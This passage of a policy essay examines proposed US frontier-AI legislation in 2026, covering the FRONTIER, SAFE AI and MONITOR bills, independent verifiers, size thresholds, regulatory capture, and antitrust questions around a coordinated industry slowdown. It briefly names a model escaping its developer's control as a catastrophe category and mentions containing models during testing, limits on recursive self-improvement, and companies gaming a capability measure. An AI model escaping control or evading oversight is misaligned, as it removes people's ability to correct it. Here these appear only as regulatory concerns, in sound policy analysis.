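In September, Senate negotiators discussed a broader draft. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that developers would have a "duty of care", a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and that the commerce secretary could demand proof that they were taking those steps. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) adds that the government could block unsafe models and that federal law would override state AI laws.

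Two other bills followed that month. Mills reports that the American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September, contains mandatory requirements, unlike Trump's order. A week later, senators proposed a bill that would make certain AI companies disclose more about their work and have the FTC enforce the rules (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The FTC already has investigators and lawyers, so Congress would not have to wait for a new office to hire them.

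### Private verifiers with a federal licence

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, took a different approach in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft of June 2026. The draft would have written CAISI into law, with a director chosen by the commerce secretary. CAISI would have kept publishing voluntary standards and testing models. It would also have gained the power to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess developers' safety measures.

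According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, hire an IVO and give it enough access to check the plan. The IVO would have judged whether the plan was good enough and whether the developer was following it. Developers would have had 15 days to report a serious safety incident to CAISI, or 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations could have brought fines of up to $1 million a day. People harmed by a model could not have sued the IVO that audited it, which would have removed one reason for an IVO to be careful.

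Trahan's office defended private verifiers in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), calling IVOs "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The office also expected state attorneys general to share enforcement, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". The claim about agility is plausible for hiring and pay, where private firms have more freedom. But the draft let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, so Congress can give a public agency some of the same freedom.

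The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it collect fees from IVOs and large developers. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year.

For three years, the draft would also have preempted state laws that specifically targeted the development of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people used AI. The preemption drew most of the criticism. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

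Republicans and Democrats also disagreed more about what CAISI should do than about whether to give it a legal basis. Later in June, the House Science Committee (2026) considered text that would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The commerce secretary would have had 60 days to set up the center.

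#### What the FRONTIER Act changed

On 23 July, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues, three of the six from each party, introduced a bill based on the first part of their June draft. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) calls it a risk-based national framework. The bill kept the draft's IVOs and added a power to stop a developer from using a dangerous model.

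The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) doesn't mention CAISI. It gives most of the work to an under secretary of commerce for AI security, a post created only by one line in the bill's definitions, which requires the commerce secretary to appoint the official. The president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The new one would need neither step, despite having to write three sets of rules within 180 days, license the IVOs and receive developers' confidential reports. The bill also dropped the $100 million a year and the special hiring powers, leaving the office with only limited fees.

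It divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the one below.

- **Frontier developers** have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or have started to. They must publish a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model.
- **Large frontier developers** also have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. They must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it.
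- **Very large frontier developers** have revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over the same period. They must also hire an IVO.

The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train a dangerous model with less computing power, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

An IVO would assess whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

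Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 2% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes. At 5%, the expected damage is $25 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability precisely enough to tell 2% from 5%, so the outcome would depend heavily on who estimated it. The bill lets the developer choose the estimator, because the developer hires the IVO.

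It does limit that choice. An applicant for an IVO licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain its methods. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and recommended a remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A cautious IVO could therefore protect itself by putting its doubts in writing. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the IVOs were still independent.

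#### Emergency orders

An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* sets out the procedure:

1. The secretary may issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
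2. A final order needs a written finding that the risk is imminent. It expires after 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
3. The developer can demand a fast hearing, where the secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.
4. The secretary must lift the order once the developer has met its conditions or the danger has passed.

If a final order followed a provisional order that ran its full term, the secretary could hold back a model for 135 days before having to make a new finding. The order could also cover models that a developer was still training or using only inside the company, which drug-style approval at the point of sale would miss. A developer that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day, compared with $1 million a day for breaking the ordinary reporting rules. Over 30 days, the penalties would total $300 million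 and $30 million, or about 6% and 0.6% of three years' revenue for a company that took in just over $5 billion in that time.

These orders would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the administration wanted to repeat its June action, Anthropic or another developer could argue that the government had to use the new procedure, with its deadlines and hearing, instead of an export letter. The bill would therefore limit the government as well as developers, though how much would depend on whether a court accepted another reason for the export controls, such as keeping a model from a foreign government.

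States could not impose new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office says the clause was aimed at safety laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still protect children and regulate companies that use AI.

The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a committee to take it up in September and to add language on containing models during testing (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By then, the wider debate was moving towards stricter rules. In a 16 September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked Senate leaders to have "the government, not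 AI companies" set binding safety standards. The coalition also asked Congress to let states go further than any federal law.

Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were. By Carpenter and Moss's test, the draft shows industry action but not yet capture, because Congress has not adopted its terms.

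### The bills of November and December

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, released in November, changed several of the July bill's weakest provisions. It would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, with a Senate-confirmed head. The office could order a developer to correct a fault even if no catastrophe was imminent. The government would assign evaluators to developers, so a company could no longer choose the one it expected to be most lenient. The revised bill would also no longer displace stronger state laws. Obernolte has not joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

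Senator Adam Schiff of California's MONITOR Act would go further. It would require a licence for each advanced model before release, which makes it the closest of the proposals to the drug law of 1962. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect make the administration's current practice official. Like Trahan's bill, it relies on IVOs for testing.

The SAFE AI Act would have the government test AI models itself. Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the bill on 19 November. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Maloy stressed that the bill would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The sponsors published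 a full discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, as meat inspectors do in packing plants, and test models before a company released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A developer would also be liable if its model harmed outsiders by doing something nobody intended.

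CAISI would also gain the power to make companies set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of their models and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as enough to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. No Progressive Era agency had a comparable power to slow a technology. The nearest parallel is the ICC's control over new trucking companies, which protected the firms already in business. A limit on every developer's progress could likewise preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began.

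Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the draft's biggest problem. But the delay would give CAISI time to hire the evaluators it needs. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed hardly any time for this.

| Proposal | Who would lead | Who would test or audit | Strongest order | State laws |
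|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Energy secretary, confirmed by the Senate | Energy Department | No release without taking part in tests | No clause displacing them |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | CAISI director, chosen by the commerce secretary | IVOs hired by developers | Loss of an IVO's licence; court-ordered compliance for developers | Displaces laws aimed at model development for three years |
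| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Under secretary, chosen by the commerce secretary | IVOs hired by developers | Suspension for 45 or 90 days | Bars new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Head of a new office, confirmed by the Senate | Evaluators assigned by the government | Corrective orders and blocking a dangerous model | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | New regulator in the Commerce Department | IVOs | Refusal of a licence to release | Stronger laws survive |
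| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | CAISI, with orders from the commerce secretary | Government staff inside companies | Blocking release; limits on the growth of capabilities | Stronger laws survive |

All of the 2026 proposals in the table would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can fire at will. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has instead called for an independent agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power plants. Five commissioners lead it. The president nominates them for staggered five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The plants it regulates pay most of its costs through fees, and federal law leaves states little say over radiation safety. An AI commission modeled fully on it would differ from the regulator in the Commerce bills on nearly every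 point, although its independence would depend on recent court decisions about the president's power to remove officials.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another plan from November, also borrows from nuclear safety but starts with existing agencies rather than a new commission. These agencies, including the Energy Department's laboratories and the intelligence and health agencies, would have six months to publish a scale of hazards, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading developers, as they do at large banks. They would have full access to models but no say over business decisions or what a model may tell its users. The examiners resemble those in the SAFE AI Act. The published scale would let developers know in advance what the government expects, which the current reviews do not.

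None of these bills had become law by early December. Any that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. WilmerHale expects more congressional investigations of AI companies early in the new year, which could change the bills before anyone votes on them.

### The case against a new agency

Some opponents of a new agency, including Castro and the Cato Institute, object to any advance permission for the same reasons they reject drug-style approval. The administration formally took the same position in its June order. But because officials have already delayed models without a licensing law, developers may face more political interference without an agency than they would under the FRONTIER Act's deadlines and hearings.

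Other opponents would rely on the courts. They argue that courts can adapt a general duty of reasonable care to new technology case by case, while a licensing rule stays the same until Congress amends it. Liability works best for common, moderate harms, since a developer that has paid for one accident has reason to prevent the next. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it too little from taking a small risk of an enormous disaster. A victim also has to show that the model caused the harm, which may be hard when the developer holds the records. The SAFE AI Act combines liability with inspection, and the inspectors' records could help courts decide such cases.

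A more practical objection is that existing agencies can do the work. Supporters of the November hazard scale call their methods "proven tools for a new threat", and the Hawley–Blumenthal, Kill Switch and FTC disclosure bills rest on a similar judgement. Existing agencies have buildings, lawyers and, at the Energy Department, staff cleared to read secret test results. A new office would start with none of these. The under secretary in the July FRONTIER Act would have had 180 days to write the industry's rules while still hiring the staff to draft them.

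Existing agencies' legal powers fit the problem less well than their staff do. The FTC can act against a developer that deceives its customers about safety, much as the Bureau of Chemistry could act against a false label, but this power does not let it decide how safe a model must be. Export controls are meant to cover what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, but a dangerous model can do harm entirely within the United States. Congress could solve this by giving an existing department new powers, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose.

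Housing AI oversight in an existing department also has a drawback, because the department's other duties could conflict with it. The Commerce Department would face the same conflict as the Agriculture Department, between promoting an industry and policing it. The Energy Department has less of a stake in AI sales, but its laboratories use advanced computing heavily and work with the companies that supply it. These conflicts don't prove that either department would favour developers, but they would give developers other officials in the same department to complain to.

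## How AI rules could favour the largest companies: fixed costs, size thresholds and agreed limits

A department could protect the largest developers even if its officials are honest and it has no interest in promoting AI sales. It might write a rule that costs every company the same amount regardless of size, or one that takes effect at a size that hurts challengers more than leaders. The government might also approve an agreement among developers to slow down.

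### The same bill for every developer

Suppose, for illustration, that obeying a federal safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. A company with annual revenue of $30 billion would spend about 0.07% of that complying, and one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. If each had been keeping a quarter of its revenue as profit, the large company's profit would fall from $7.5 billion to $7.48 billion, and the small one's from $25 million to $5 million.

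There are no real prices yet for complying with frontier safety rules, because no IVO has held a federal licence or charged a developer for an assessment. In a study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of the quality management system that the EU's proposed AI law would require for high-risk uses such as hiring software. A company would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A frontier developer's costs would be much higher, because it would also have to pay for security, outside auditors and tests for dangerous capabilities. But the quality management system alone would be a small expense for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

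Waiting for a review could cost a company more than the paperwork. A start-up that spends $10 million a month on staff and computers would spend $20 million during a two-month review, and it might have nothing else to sell. A large developer could keep selling its older models while it waited.

Small companies also have to find out what the rules are. In August 2026 the White House took OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others through its framework for reviewing models. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. Publishing the framework would remove this disadvantage at almost no cost.

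### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that raises its own costs. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company that tries to ruin competitors by selling below cost loses money first and may never recover it. But raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if they all stay in business, because they have to charge more or sell less.

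Suppose a large developer can serve a customer for $6 and its small rivals can do so for $10. Competition among the rivals keeps the price at about $10, so the large developer earns $4 from each of its 100 customers, or $400. A new rule then adds $1 per customer to the large developer's costs and $4 to its rivals' costs. The price rises to $14. The large developer loses ten customers but earns $7 from each of the other 90, for a total of $630. In general, the rule helps the large company when

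(p₁ − c₁)q₁ > (p₀ − c₀)q₀

where p is the price, c is the company's own cost per customer and q is its number of customers, before (0) and after (1) the rule.

The economist Oliver Williamson described a case of this kind in 1968. Large American coal companies, which had mechanised their mines, accepted high union wages across the industry. The wages hurt small mines more because those mines relied more on labour.

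Unlike the cost in this example, a flat $20 million a year does not make each additional customer more expensive to serve, so prices need not rise straight away. Incumbents gain later, when a rival leaves the market or a new company decides not to enter.

In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) measured how the EU's data protection law affected concentration after it took effect in May 2018. They tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors in the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and a standard measure of concentration rose by 17%. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it persisted in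 advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen and colleagues (2022) found a longer-lasting effect on phone apps. About a third of the apps in Google's store left, and the number of new ones fell by half. Neither result shows that large companies wanted the law, and American technology companies had lobbied to weaken it. A website owner worried about fines might simply trust a famous supplier more. A hospital choosing an AI model under a new liability law could reason the same way, even if the small developer's model was just as safe.

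### Who bears which duty under the FRONTIER Act

Congress can avoid much of the fixed-cost problem by exempting small companies. The July FRONTIER Act does this with its three tiers. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and one of the sponsors, said the bill focused on a "handful of companies", not start-ups (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

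The revenue and spending figures in the table cover the previous three years. A company has to pass both to enter a higher tier.

| Duty | Frontier developer: model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Large: also over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending | Very large: also over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
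| Report serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for an outside audit every year | No | Yes | Yes |
| Register each year and pay a fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay an IVO for an assessment at least every six months | No | No | Yes |

Drug approval burdened small companies most because they had to meet the same standard of proof as large ones. The FRONTIER Act would reverse this. A newcomer that trained its models with less than 10²⁶ operations would have no duties, and only the biggest developers would pay for an IVO, so a start-up would have a small cost advantage over OpenAI.

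The bill could protect incumbents through its middle tier. Revenue of $50 million over three years is less than $17 million a year, so a company that had just entered the tier could not cover the assumed $20 million from sales. But it would also be spending at least $333 million a year on AI, and $20 million is about 6% of that. For a company at the bottom of the top tier, the same amount would be about 0.6% of AI spending. The heaviest relative burden would therefore fall on well-funded challengers just starting to sell their models, which are the companies most likely to threaten the leaders. The size of this burden would depend on the cost of the yearly audit, since these companies would not need an IVO.

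The registration requirement is less of a barrier than it sounds. The U.S. House text bars a large developer from operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement, but the statement mainly identifies the company and its owners. Rivals could not object to it, whereas established truckers could object to a newcomer's licence. The fees have to cover the cost of running the registry, but the bill doesn't specify how to divide them among companies. An equal fee for each company would be another fixed cost, while a fee based on revenue would not.

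The double test also leaves a gap in safety, because a model's danger does not depend on its owner's sales. A laboratory that spent $12 billion on a model for its own research and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no audit.

### Near the line

A threshold gives a company a reason to stay just below it. French labour law imposes many extra duties on companies with 50 or more employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of companies just under that size. An AI developer close to a $5 billion threshold could put off a product launch or refuse a merger with another mid-sized company. The incumbents would then face weaker competition.

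The effect would probably be small at the top. If an IVO cost $20 million a year, a growing company would soon earn enough extra revenue to make crossing the threshold worthwhile. The three-year measure also makes the threshold harder to avoid, because delaying one month's sales would barely change the total. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which adapts banking rules to AI, recommends measures based on past data for a similar reason. A company could not avoid the threshold by splitting itself up either, because its affiliates count too.

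The deadlines favour companies that are already large. Those companies would have at least a year to hire an IVO after the first one able to take clients got its licence. A developer that crossed the size threshold years later would have only 90 days, perhaps with a choice of just a few firms already working for its competitors. Giving every developer a year would remove that advantage, but it would also leave a fast-growing company without an assessment for longer.

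The July bill lets the under secretary raise the thresholds, with good reason. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold catches companies further from the frontier. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that it eventually covers small companies that can't afford to comply. Inflation also pushes smaller companies over thresholds set in dollars.

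The bill's ban on lowering the thresholds is harder to defend. Suppose a model with a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods halve that each year. In two years a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not apply. The bill tells the under secretary to set thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, but doesn't let the under secretary lower the thresholds when that is necessary to cover them.

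It would also make lobbying one-sided. A company just above a threshold could ask the under secretary to raise it, while anyone who wanted wider coverage would have to persuade Congress. The review required every two years covers only whether an increase is justified. If officials kept raising the top threshold at developers' request, fewer and fewer companies would need an IVO. That would be corrosive capture, in which the industry weakens a rule, and the largest companies could be among those that benefit.

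### Developers that give their models away

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. The tiers would treat these open-weight developers like other developers of the same size, but some safety duties assume that a developer controls its model after release. Ball points out that open-weight developers often can't monitor how people use their models, and that users can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power.

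A very large open-weight developer could therefore have trouble showing an IVO that it was still controlling a model's risks. A company that ran a similar model on its own computers could point to its monitoring and its ability to cut off customers. If IVOs treated monitoring as essential, they would favour this second approach, which OpenAI and Anthropic use to sell their most capable models. That would not by itself be evidence of capture, because the difference in risk may be real. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks, but said this could change.

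The bill may also reach small companies that adapt open models. Its count of computing power includes both the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). A start-up that downloaded a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tuned it for lawyers might therefore count as a frontier developer, even if its own training used only a tiny fraction of that computing power. It would then have to publish a report and file incident reports, or face the bill's daily fines. Congress could avoid this by counting only the computing power a company used itself, but the bill would then not cover a developer that made someone else's model much more dangerous with a small amount of training.

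### The companies' proposals to slow down together

So far the government has written the rules, but in 2026 AI companies also began to propose common limits on their own development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in July senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. The companies might all prefer to slow down together, but a company that slows down alone loses customers to the others.

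On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. He wrote that a coordinated approach would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

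Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day, though Altman said the work need not wait for an exemption. President Trump rejected the calls. Later that month, six companies signed the White House accord, which covered internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Basu summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

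Amodei had reason to worry about antitrust law. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds of agreement without hearing any justification. Lawfare explains that an agreed pause could be one of these, because it resembles a pact to limit output. A safety purpose might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

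#### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them on 18 September and asked to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. Huamani reports that they object to the attempt to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", not to a company slowing down on its own.

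The subscribers also accept the companies' right to ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. In 1961, after railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers, the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not stop competitors from lobbying together, even if they want to harm a rival. AI developers can therefore jointly ask Congress for a speed limit, but they may break the law if they set one themselves.

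### How far the comparison with pooling goes

The railroad pools were also agreements to restrain competition that each member had a reason to break. Albert Fink wanted government authority behind his pool in 1876 because voluntary cooperation kept failing, and Amodei wants government support because some forms of coordination are legally risky. In both cases, customers would get less than they would under competition. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed slowing down.

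The main difference is the purpose the companies give. Railroad pools kept rates up without making the public safer. A slowdown in AI could protect people who are not customers, and the summer's break-ins showed that the danger was real. The companies also have not proposed to share customers or revenue, so they could still compete on price. But a safety purpose is easy to claim. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled the case. Amodei's plan differs from that agreement because it would slow the hazardous technology itself rather than a safeguard.

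The kind of limit also determines who benefits. Suppose one developer's best model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a rival's scores 80. The rival can catch up if both must stop at 110, but it stays 20 points behind if both may improve by only ten points a year, for as long as that limit lasts. A ceiling could help challengers, while a speed limit could preserve the leader's advantage. Amodei's second essay, from November, calls for legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI systems that develop their successors (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Whether this protected Anthropic's lead would depend on whether it applied to companies still catching up.

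#### A yardstick that each company reads for itself

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to pass a certain level of ability until they can monitor their models well enough. He would measure ability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after its first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his hope that it will "inform shared safety standards" and considers it a good candidate for one such measure.

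Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. With natural logarithms, a loss of L means the model gave the correct next fragment a typical probability of e^(−L). The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which its models began to solve open mathematical problems. That corresponds to a rise in the typical probability from about 37% to 47%.

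Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but identified three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of ability. Companies could also game the measure. And a limit on the first stage of training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

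Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so the companies' numbers can't be compared. A railroad pool would have had the same problem if each member had weighed freight on its own scales. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's essays name no outside verifier, while Kaplan's reply suggests evaluators inside the companies.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once companies put all their effort into the methods the cap still allowed.

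Companies could cooperate on safety without agreeing on a limit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint testing and information sharing. Another article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC issue guidance saying they would weigh the benefits of good-faith safety research. This antitrust relief would be much narrower than permission to agree on when to release models. If a limit on development is necessary, Congress could set it by law instead of leaving companies to agree on one and enforce it themselves.

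### Do technology companies want barriers?

All this would matter less if the largest developers had no interest in using rules against competitors. Ball argues that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition in recent decades". He worries more that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could press a central AI regulator to restrict products that threaten their work. Under his plan, the government would authorise competing private bodies, and developers would choose whether to join.

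The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024 supports him. The bill would have placed safety duties only on developers of the most expensive models. Large parts of the industry fought it as hard as they could, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. Companies that wanted a barrier to competitors would have had reason to welcome the bill, although its exemption for cheaper models would have made it a weak barrier.

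Large companies have sometimes backed rules that would require more change from their competitors than from themselves. Amazon resisted collecting state sales taxes for years, then backed a federal bill in 2013 that would have made other online sellers collect them too. By then it was building warehouses in many states and had to collect the taxes there anyway. eBay, whose sellers were mostly small, opposed the bill. In 2021 Mark Zuckerberg proposed that internet platforms keep their legal protection for users' posts only if they had systems for finding unlawful content, which Facebook already had.

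AI developers have gone further than either. Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which Khan (2026) examines provision by provision in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and Amodei said the government should be able to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). These requests make Ball's generalisation out of date for AI, but they don't prove that the companies want protection from competitors. Amodei has repeatedly said that rules should spare smaller companies that are not at the frontier, as an article in Lawfare recounts. Such an exemption does little to weaken Anthropic's position while the exempt companies remain far behind. Its position on exempting a challenger that had almost caught up would be better evidence of its motives.

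## Appointments, expertise and lobbying

Even a rule that treats challengers fairly can fail if the officials who enforce it favour the largest companies. Reformers often hope that experts will be harder to influence than politicians. The early commissions provide only limited evidence of whether they are, because presidents seldom appointed experts to them.

### Commissioners who learned on the job

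Many supporters of the ICC valued it as a replacement for juries. Juries could disagree about whether the same freight rate was reasonable, and railroad lawyers complained that jurors disliked corporations. Commissioners who heard similar cases for years could apply a single standard and learn the subject on the job. As governor of Illinois, Shelby Cullom had wanted railroad commissioners who would "become students of the great subject of transportation". John Reagan preferred "an honest court and an honest jury", and suspected that commissioners would be easier on the railroads than juries would.

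President Grover Cleveland chose William Morrison, a former congressman, for the ICC. Cullom complained to Cleveland that Morrison "knows nothing about the subject whatever". Later presidents also chose many lawyers and politicians.

| Members' background | ICC, 1887–1935 | FTC, 1914–1935 |
|---|---|---|
| Total members | 43 | 25 |
| Lawyers | 30 | 19 |
| Former politicians or party officials | 15 | 10 |
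| Some earlier experience of the subject | 22 | 6 |

The ICC's figure for experience is generous because it includes former railroad employees of every rank, down to brakemen. The FTC's first members included a newspaper editor and Edward Hurley, a businessman who had dropped out of elementary school.

Newman, whose history of the packers' campaign covers the 1906 meat law, also studied the FTC from 1914 to 1929 and ties its periods of business influence to particular appointments. In 1925, for example, President Calvin Coolidge appointed William Humphrey, a former Republican congressman, and the new majority began settling more cases informally and without publicity. Congress had not changed the FTC's statute, whereas the ICC became protective of railroads only after Congress gave it new instructions in 1920. A good law may therefore offer little protection if a president can change an agency's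 direction with one appointment. But Coolidge had just won an election, so the change at the FTC could reflect voters' preferences as well as pressure from business.

These histories only weakly support the belief that experts resist capture. Expertise helps officials recognise false claims, but it doesn't give them a reason to challenge those claims. The ICC had few experts, yet it refused the railroads' requests for general rate increases from 1910 to 1917. Scientists led both the Bureau of Animal Industry, which defied the Chicago stockyards, and the Bureau of Chemistry, where Harvey Wiley tried to help the straight whiskey distillers.

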